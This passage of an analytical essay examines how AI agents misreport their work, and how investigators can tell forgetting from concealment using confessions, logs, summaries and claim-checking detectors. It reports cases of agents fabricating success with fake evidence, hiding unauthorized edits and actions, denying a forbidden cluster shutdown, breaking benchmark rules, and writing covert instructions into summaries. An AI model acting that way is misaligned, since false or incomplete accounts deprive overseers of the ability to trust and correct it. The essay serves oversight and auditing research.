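An agent might hide an action because admitting it would lower its score in training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) tries to remove this incentive. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a *confession*, a second output in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. In training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation doesn't lower the main answer's score.

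In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. The first sentence was marked "(12)" but had eleven words. The model had already written in its reasoning that the counts might not be exact, and in its confession it wrote that it hadn't met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The share of violations that it failed to confess is

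missed violations = 0.044 / P(violation)

The model failed to confess 8.8% of its violations if it broke an instruction in half of the cases, and 22% if it broke one in a fifth of them.

OpenAI examined the missed violations and attributed almost all of them to genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. This is the most direct evidence that models sometimes misreport without knowing it. But it is the developer's own interpretation, and a model that had successfully hidden a violation might also look confused.

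The system cards that Fayyazi and colleagues cite describe a different kind of misreport. In OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Preview, a model marked an equation as "computed and verified" although it knew this was false. In Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, early versions hid unauthorized edits from the change history. Other official statements don't distinguish forgetting from concealment. OpenAI's head of safety systems gave "how it communicates back to the user" as one reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a phrase that could cover both.

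A confession can help an investigator if the agent admits to an action it left out of its report. The agent still had the information, so forgetting doesn't explain the omission. If the agent leaves the action out of both, the result is hard to interpret. Honesty training doesn't restore lost context, so an agent that lost its record of a deletion to compaction would honestly confess nothing. A false "nothing to confess" is also as hard to check as the original report. OpenAI's confessions covered only the model's last answer, which is a much easier case than a session of several hundred actions.

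### Restoring the record

An investigator can test for forgetting directly by applying the previous section's comparison to a single action, checking how often the agent mentions it in reports written from the compacted context and from the full history. Each context needs many reports because sampling is random. Suppose the agent mentions the deletion in none of 20 reports from the compacted context and in 14 of 20 from the full history. Losing the record then explains most of the omission. If none of the 20 reports from the full history mention it either, forgetting isn't the main cause.

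Telling forgetting from concealment is possible only if someone has kept the history. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that when a system rewrites a record in place, the removed material can't be restored.

It is safer for the investigator to restore the record by putting the original messages back where they were, without announcing it. A new message with the complete action log may lead the agent to suspect that someone is checking. An agent that had been hiding the deletion might then report it, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that it had forgotten.

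Fayyazi and colleagues tried inserting the true log in simulated office and operations tasks. Their agents sometimes learned that an action was forbidden, took it anyway and then asked for permission. In one set of such runs, 80% of the reports were false, and adding the log lowered this only to 71%. Forgetting was an unlikely cause, because the facts were in the context before the log was added.

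It is less certain whether these false reports were concealment. In a typical report, the agent said it couldn't complete the action because permission was denied, although it had already completed it. The denial came after the action, and models tend to give recent text too much weight, so an agent could have been confused about the order. But confusion is a poor explanation for one published run, in which the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had stopped a computing cluster without permission and that this broke the policy. It then asked for permission, didn't get it, and reported that it hadn't stopped the cluster.

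The rate of false reports after a knowing violation ranged from 5% to 71% across four models, so one model's rate is weak evidence about another's. These figures count only reports that contradict the log, not reports that leave the action out.

### Comparing harmful and harmless actions

If an agent is hiding things, it should leave out embarrassing actions more often than harmless ones. For actions of the same age and type, an investigator can compute

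gap = (share of harmful actions omitted) − (share of harmless actions omitted)

Truncation removes old steps whatever they contain, so it should omit damaging and harmless actions at about the same rate, leaving a gap near zero. Concealment should produce a positive gap, because the agent omits damaging actions more often. If the agent is trying to be useful, brevity should produce a negative gap, because a user needs to hear about a deleted database more than about a deleted temporary file. Concealment could therefore cancel out the effect of brevity and leave no gap.

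One incident isn't enough for this test. An investigator would need about 95 actions of each kind to tell an omission rate of 70% from one of 50% with reasonable reliability. The actions should also be as similar as possible. Fayyazi and colleagues' tasks would suit this well because each comes in two versions that differ in a single fact, which makes the same action allowed in one and forbidden in the other.

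*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) covers 739 runs in which an agent damaged a database. In 123 runs the agent wrote no report, nearly always because it had reached its limit on turns. An automatic check flagged 49 of the 616 written reports for omitting or denying the change. The researchers read those 49 and judged 23 accurate, including one that named the dropped table and then said that another table was untouched. The remaining 26 are 4.2% of the written reports.

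These agents nearly always mentioned the damage when they wrote a report. But in the real coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the average report left out about 90% of the agent's actions. The tasks and counting rules differ too much for an exact comparison, but if concealment were widespread, we would expect agents to leave out damage more often than other actions. Agents may still behave differently when they have broken a rule than when they have made a mistake.

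Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say their results don't show intent. Only 5.3% of the claims in their reports were about something the agent hadn't done, such as "I didn't touch the production database." Such claims would be more revealing than omissions, because an agent might omit an action just to save space, which wouldn't explain why it added a denial.

### Fabricated success in failed runs

Zhao and colleagues' study of failed runs is harder to explain by forgetting. They ran seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses on command-line tasks. For each of 1,184 failed runs, human annotators corrected a model's draft labels and marked three steps:

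- the decisive error, typically at step 7
- the point after which the agent never recovered, typically around step 12
- the first visible sign of failure, typically around step 16

In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed results or completion and backed the claim with fake evidence. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery, and the median start was at that point.

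Forgetting should depend mainly on how much history has built up, not on whether the run can still succeed. The typical failed run was also short, with 27 steps, or about 48,000 tokens at the login-fix session's rate of tokens per step, so most of the history was probably still in the context. Even an agent that has lost part of its history would normally know that it has just made up a test result.

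The timing of fabrications is weaker evidence than it looks for Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that fabrication is a response to failure and not a cause of it. More than half of a typical failed run comes after the point of no recovery, so perhaps 55% of fabrications would start there even if they started at random steps. Agents also tend to claim success near the end of a run, whether or not the claim is true. The annotators placed the point of no recovery in hindsight, and an agent that fabricates a result and never returns to the real problem has, almost by definition, stopped recovering by the time it fabricates. In some runs, the fabrication may itself have ended the recovery.

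It is also unclear how many of these agents recognized that they had failed. The most common cause of decisive errors, at 30.7%, was a false assumption that the agent hadn't checked. An agent might write placeholder data because it believes the task allows this, and then report the task as finished. To distinguish this from concealment, someone would have to check whether the agent acknowledged the failure in its reasoning, or rerun the last steps after telling the agent that an unfinished task is acceptable. If the agent then stopped fabricating data, it evidently could have reported the failure the first time but was under pressure to claim success.

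Some agents in this position fabricated nothing. In 18% of the failed runs, the agent stopped soon after the point of no recovery, sometimes after declaring failure.

### When the summary leaves the action out

The strongest objection to a verdict of forgetting is that the agent may have concealed the deletion earlier, when the session was summarized. The agent's own model usually writes the summary, with the full record in view. If it left the deletion out on purpose, the later report would still pass every test for honesty, because the information was no longer available to the agent.

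According to *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI disclosed that some models in training had put unauthorized instructions into their compaction summaries. A model that does this might also hide its actions, although the two behaviors are different.

The investigator can apply the same tests to the summary. If there were several compactions, the investigator first has to find the summary that first left out the deletion. For example, if the deletion is in the first summary but not the second, only the second needs testing, because the model that wrote the third had no record of the deletion to conceal. The investigator should also check that the harness hadn't dropped the old messages before the model wrote the summary being tested.

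The model can then summarize the same history again, perhaps 20 times with the usual prompt and 20 times with an added instruction to list every deletion. If the deletion is missing from nearly all of the first 20 summaries but appears in nearly all of the second 20, the usual prompt probably caused the omission. This doesn't fully rule out concealment, since a model might hide a deletion until someone asks about deletions.

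A better test changes the history rather than the prompt. At the start, the user permits the agent to delete test files in one version and forbids it in the other. Everything after that is the same, including the deletion. Summaries written to help the agent continue should mention the forbidden deletion at least as often as the permitted one, since the agent may have to fix it. If the model mentioned the permitted deletion in 15 of 20 summaries and the forbidden one in only 4 of 20, that would be good evidence of selective omission, and neither the length limit nor the focus on next steps would explain the difference.

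Another control is to have other models summarize the same history. In the CompAct-Bench search for a yacht, most of the models left out the same name, although none had done the search and so had no mistake of their own to hide. If other models leave out the login agent's deletion as often as its own model does, the cause is more likely to be the usual focus of summaries on unfinished work than concealment.

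## Rebuilding the history from files and logs

An agent that has lost an action from its context may still find traces of it on disk, in a database or in a saved copy of the session. What it can recover depends on the kind of action and where it looks.

### What different actions leave behind

Suppose the sales agent has finished its work after several compactions. During the session it edited a reporting script, read about forty files and imported the March orders. It switched off the database's check for duplicate orders during the import and switched it back on afterwards. It also tried and failed three times to write to the finance department's database. It had a reason for skipping bad rows instead of stopping the import.

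The agent can still examine the edited script and the imported orders. Its reads changed nothing. The duplicate check is on, as it was at the start, and the finance database looks as if the agent had never tried to write to it. The agent gave its reason for skipping bad rows only in its own text.

The agent may have other sources besides the files themselves. *Version control* software such as Git stores a project as a series of *commits*, which are dated snapshots, each with an author and a short message. The agent may have kept notes in a file. The harness may have saved a *transcript* of the whole conversation, including the user's instructions, the agent's messages, and the tool calls with their results. The action log contains only the calls and, in this example, their results. One file often serves as both.

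| Source | Edit still in place | Change later undone | Read | Failed attempt | Reason for a choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working directory | Yes, but not who made it | No | No | Rarely | No |
| Version control | Yes, for files it tracks | Only if a commit came in between | No | No | If a commit message gives it |
| Agent's notes | If the agent noted it | If noted | If noted | If noted | If noted |
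| Saved transcript | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the agent wrote it down and the harness saved it |
| Action log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

People often turn to version control first. In *Auto-injected summarization and loss of context*, a complaint on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reports that after a summary the agent could not tell which files it had updated. The user worked around this by opening a new chat and providing the plan and the output of `git diff`, which lists the differences between the current files and an earlier snapshot. The diff shows edits that are still in place, but not edits that the agent made and reversed between two commits.

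Files also tend to lack the same information as summaries. The summaries in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) keep outcomes, including failures, but not the process, such as which files the agent read. The working directory preserves even less of the history, because it contains only the outcomes that lasted.

Notes can fill some of these gaps, because the agent can write them while the action is still in its context and later compactions don't rewrite the file. But the agent may not write them, even when instructed to. In *Working With Claude Code Transcripts*, Massey (2025) describes giving Claude Code detailed instructions to keep a transcript of its own sessions. It either didn't write one or wrote "transcripts" that contained summaries, and he gave up on the idea.

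Some harnesses keep such notes automatically. The harness in *Building an internal agent* keeps a list of files and adds an entry each time the agent reads one, including which lines it read. Without such a list, reads are the easiest actions to lose. *Compressing Context* (Luan, 2025) describes a more modest measure at Factory, whose summaries include "breadcrumbs" such as file paths and function names so that the agent can look things up again. However, the agent can only use a file path to find the file's current contents, which may not show what the agent did to it.

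Reasons are hard to recover even from a transcript. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning text, with a median length of 40 characters. They think this text only summarizes the reasoning. If a user asks months later why the agent skipped the bad rows, the transcript may well show only that it skipped them.

### Saved transcripts in current products

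Claude Code stores a full log of every session on the user's machine. According to Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, the documentation for a program that collects these logs, Claude Code only adds to a transcript and keeps a separate file for each subagent. The subagents' files include reads that never entered the main agent's context. Willison (2025) warns that Claude Code deletes the logs after 30 days by default, though a setting can delay this for centuries. His *A new way to extract detailed transcripts from Claude Code* describes a tool he wrote to turn the logs into readable web pages.

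A person can use such a log to check the agent's work, but the agent can use it only if the harness provides its location. Katz explains in *Dynamic context discovery* that Cursor gives the agent a reference to the history file after each summary. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) similarly writes the entire conversation to a file when the agent's window is 99% full. It then puts the file's path into the summary, along with an index of the files the agent has worked on. The paper calls this "effectively non-lossy" because the agent can look up any detail.

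In principle, an agent can recover lost history if the harness keeps every message and lets the agent read selected parts. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that needs one result from a long series of coin tosses. Its summaries will eventually lose some of the results, but it can look up the toss in the saved messages.

Some evidence also suggests that agents can search long texts well. On seven long-document benchmarks, Belcak and colleagues put the documents into files for the agent to search instead of giving the model the full text. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +40 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and settings. In one benchmark, the agent has to find 32 numbers scattered through a text, which is somewhat like finding every file it deleted. But in these tests the agent had a question and knew that the answer was in the files.

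Katz writes that Cursor's agent can search the history if it "knows that it needs more details". The need is obvious when the user asks for an exact error message that isn't in the summary. But an agent writing a final report on its work often doesn't know that details are missing. For example, it may not notice that the summary leaves out a sessions file it deleted and then restored.

An agent that searches its history can still search for the wrong word. A search for "delete" won't find the command `rm sessions.json`, which deletes the file without using that word. Cursor also saves long outputs as files, and the agent checks the end of such a file first, then reads more if it needs to. If it stops at the end, it could miss the 188 rejected rows in the middle of the import's output.

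Sometimes the agent can't read the full history. In the role-playing chat described earlier, EshAlora found that after one compaction the transcript file contained nothing from before that night. The model then tried a tool that reads past chats and reported the reply "Content redacted", because a safety classifier had flagged the chat. Another chat in the same project kept its full transcript through a compaction. This is one user's account, and EshAlora doesn't know why the older text disappeared, but it shows that a harness can point the agent to a full record that doesn't exist.

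### Five strategies on three long benchmarks

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, from October 2026, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested whether a saved copy of the history helps agents with long tasks. They used a single harness, OpenCode, and three benchmarks with time limits of 6 to 10 hours per run:

- In PaperBench, the agent writes code to replicate a machine-learning paper.
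- In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a command-line program from the documentation and a copy that it can run but not read.
- In PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model to do better on a given test.

Because such runs are expensive, they used three papers, two programs and six combinations of model and test, with two runs for each setting.

They first varied the token count at which the harness compacts, from 160,000 to 380,000, using ordinary summaries throughout. The table shows the average number of compactions per run.

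| Model | Context window | Compacting at 160,000 tokens | Compacting at 380,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.05 million | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 400,000 | 27.7 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 million | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The compaction threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench when the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. In the runs with the most compactions, it spent most of its time repeating the same tests and rereading files. Its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly flat. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion, and Gemini compacted too rarely for its results to mean much.

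They then compared five strategies at the 160,000-token threshold. These are the PaperBench scores for the two OpenAI models.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model writes a summary | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| The same, and the harness clears old tool results | About the same | About the same |
| The same, and the harness saves the full context to a file | About the same | About 0.24 |
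| The harness removes older reasoning before the summary | 0.43 | No drop |
| A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same with all five strategies. No strategy, including the one that saved everything, clearly beat the plain summary for any model on any of the three benchmarks.

The summary included the saved file's location, but Salle and colleagues don't report how often the agents opened it. The result would be stronger evidence that the agents didn't need the old history for these tasks if they read the file often. If they rarely did, it shows only that offering a file isn't enough.

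The paper also doesn't explain why GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with the file. The file may have been too large to read safely. It contained everything that had been in the context, so reading all of it would bring the agent back to the threshold and trigger another compaction. This model performed badly with repeated compaction. But each score comes from only about six runs, so some of the drop could be chance.

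### The rules that went missing

ProgramBench gives the agent three rules: don't copy the original program's code or files, don't use the internet, and write an original program. These rules are in the user's first message, and in this setup the summary replaced that message too. A judge model checked whether each summary still included the rules, and its verdicts agreed well with one researcher's on a sample of 110 summaries.

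The prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but the first summary in a run was still missing an average of 0.92 of the three rules, about a third. That average rose to 1.93 by the tenth summary and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Because the models differ this much, the rise in omissions over a run partly reflects which runs last that long. GPT-5.3-Codex compacted most often, so its summaries probably make up much of the data at the thirtieth compaction.

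Salle and colleagues found only weak evidence that losing a rule led agents to break it. They looked at runs in which the agent hadn't broken a rule before its first compaction. Agents broke a given rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) when the summary left it out, and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) when the summary kept it. This difference could easily be chance. *Governance Decay*, described earlier, found that losing rules had a much larger effect, but every session in that study ended with a request that would break the rule. In Salle and colleagues' runs, the agent usually had no occasion to break one.

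Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 rule-breaking runs, so compaction can't explain most of its cheating. The two GPT models usually broke a rule after a summary that had left it out. But their summaries left out most rules nearly every time, so this timing is weak evidence that the omissions caused the cheating.

In the 44 real coding sessions from the same paper, summaries lost 36% of the instructions about how the agent should work. The agent could recover an instruction like "Tell me about anything you delete" from a saved transcript, but not from the project's files.

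### Why good scores don't imply a good account

Like SWE-bench, all three benchmarks grade what the agent leaves behind, not whether it can say what it tried, what failed or what it reversed. After a compaction, the agent can reread its files and continue, much as the coding agents in CompAct-Bench did. When Belcak and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a fresh context after every action, it solved 70.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.0% with its full history.

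Salle and colleagues recalculated the results for ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, giving a zero to every run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task, however many compactions a run had. The recalculated scores fell from 0.03 below that average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more. Longer runs have more compactions and more time to break a rule, and the number of violations was small, so this doesn't show that compaction caused them. But under the ordinary scoring, a run that used forbidden code could score as well as one that followed the rules, and if its last summary had left out the rule, the agent would have had no reason to mention the breach in a report.

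### Building a report from the log

A harness can start the report from the action log instead of relying on the agent's memory.

| Kind of entry | Entries | Changed something or tried to |
|---|---|---|
| Reads, searches and queries | 41 | 0 |
| Comparison of the totals with the ledger | 1 | 0 |
| Edits to the sales report and its chart | 12 | 12 |
| Import of the March orders | 1 | 1 |
| Switching the duplicate check off and on | 2 | 2 |
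| Failed writes to the finance database | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 18 |

A program first selects the 18 entries that record a change or an attempted change. It can classify dedicated tools by name, since an "edit file" tool edits files. Shell commands are harder to classify, because `python update.py` could do anything. The safest rule is to select every command that isn't on a list of harmless ones, though this causes some false alarms.

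Next, the program or a second model links each claim in the agent's report to the relevant entries. The verdicts below follow *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), which distinguishes claims that the records support, claims that they contradict and claims that can't be decided from them.

| Claim in the agent's report | Entries | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Updated the sales report and chart" | 12 edits | Supported |
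| "Imported all 5,000 March orders" | 1 import, with "188 rows rejected" in the result | Contradicted |
| "Totals match the ledger" | 1 comparison, made before the last 4 edits | Undecidable |
| "Sent the figures to the regional managers" | None | Contradicted if the log is complete, otherwise undecidable |

The claim about the totals needs more care than the one about the edits. The log records an edit as a call, but "totals match" describes a result, so the link has to lead to a check of that result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend treating the two kinds of claim differently. About a third of the claims in their sessions described results. In the sales agent's case there was a check, but the agent changed the report afterwards.

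A link also has to lead to the right kind of action. In one of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the agent reported that it had created a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code into a project. The log had eleven commands that only looked up information about the project's automated tests, and none that created a pull request. A program that matched words like "GitHub" might have accepted those lookups as evidence of the pull request.

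Finally, the program lists the selected entries that no claim covers:

uncovered share = (selected entries without a claim) / (selected entries) = 5/18 ≈ 28%

These are the two changes to the duplicate check and the three failed writes to the finance database. The corrected report needs only a few more lines:

- The database rejected 188 of the 5,000 March orders.
- The duplicate check was off during the import.
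- Three attempts to write to the finance database failed.
- The log contains no message to the regional managers.
- Nobody compared the final totals with the ledger.

The selection step greatly changes the count. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's omission measure uses all 60 entries and matches each claim to at most one. Three of the four claims have a matching entry, so the agent's report would score 1 − 3/60 = 95% omission, almost exactly the median in their study. But the report covers 13 of the 18 entries that matter, and the other five fit into two lines.

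### Checking claims automatically

Linking claims to entries takes judgment, and the model that did this for Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich was too lenient. More recent results are better. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector for false or unsupported claims, drawing on the same collection of coding sessions. The detector reads the report and the record of the work that preceded it, finds the checkable claims, and gives a verdict on each with evidence.

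Two of the researchers had checked 435 reports by hand and found at least one such claim in 37% of them. On the 419 reports they could use for the test, the detector reached a macro-F1 of 93%, which is the average of its F1 scores for finding faithful and unfaithful reports. GPT-6 Astra scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. So a capable model seems to detect these claims fairly well, and better with a list of the usual kinds of error. The same team designed the detector and labeled the reports, which may have inflated the detector's score.

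The detector starts from what the report claims, so it would miss the switched-off duplicate check, which the report doesn't mention. A harness would still have to search the log for changes that the report leaves out.

### What a log can't show

If the sales agent runs `python fix_dates.py` and the script rewrites 340 order files, the log has only one entry. A harness can compare the files before and after the command and attach the list of changed files to the entry. This works for files, but not for emails or changes to another company's database.

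A call can also succeed without having the intended effect. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and claimed that this ensured they would exist. The log would show the edit, but the routine that the code called discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment. The user got the same errors after restarting the server.

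Some effects of an agent's actions are recorded more reliably by another system than by the agent's own log. Zhao describes a fictional firm whose agent emails documents to people outside the company. The agent's log records the request to send an email, while the company's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, independently records what was delivered and to whom. If the two disagree, the gateway's record is better evidence of what was sent outside the company.

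Zhao also distinguishes a log's integrity from its completeness. Digital signatures can show that nobody has altered an entry since the harness wrote it, but not that every action has an entry. If a script started by the agent sends an email, the gateway would have the email, but the action log may contain only the command that started the script.

Whether a log is complete matters most when a report claims that something didn't happen. One logged deletion contradicts "I deleted nothing", but a log with no deletions supports the claim only if we know that any deletion would have been logged. The log is weaker evidence if the agent could have edited it. Claude Code's transcripts are ordinary files on the user's machine, so an agent with shell access could probably change or delete them.

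Some claims can't be settled even with careful work. Yang and colleagues examined 395 claims that an agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user disputed them. For 56 of these (14%), the researchers couldn't tell from the records what state the work had been in at the time, so they couldn't say what kind of error the agent had made. A report built from a log could list such gaps. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) mentions evidence records for public registries that state which claims they support and which they don't. Similarly, the sales agent's report could state that the log doesn't cover messages sent by scripts.

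The full record can also be too long for an agent to read at once. At the token rate of the login-fix session, a record of 1,000 actions would take about 1.5 million tokens, more than a 1-million-token window can hold. An agent that tried to read it all before reporting would trigger another compaction, and its report would again depend on a summary.

The harness can reduce this risk by having an ordinary program do the selecting and counting. *chsum*, a tool that makes work logs from Claude Code conversations, copies or computes every line of its digests, so no model can invent one. It labels its one output written by a model. However, a program that copies an agent's statements will also copy the false ones. For the sales agent, the program should therefore copy the 18 selected calls and their results, not the agent's messages about them. The agent can still write the summary at the top,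 and a reader can check it against the list below.
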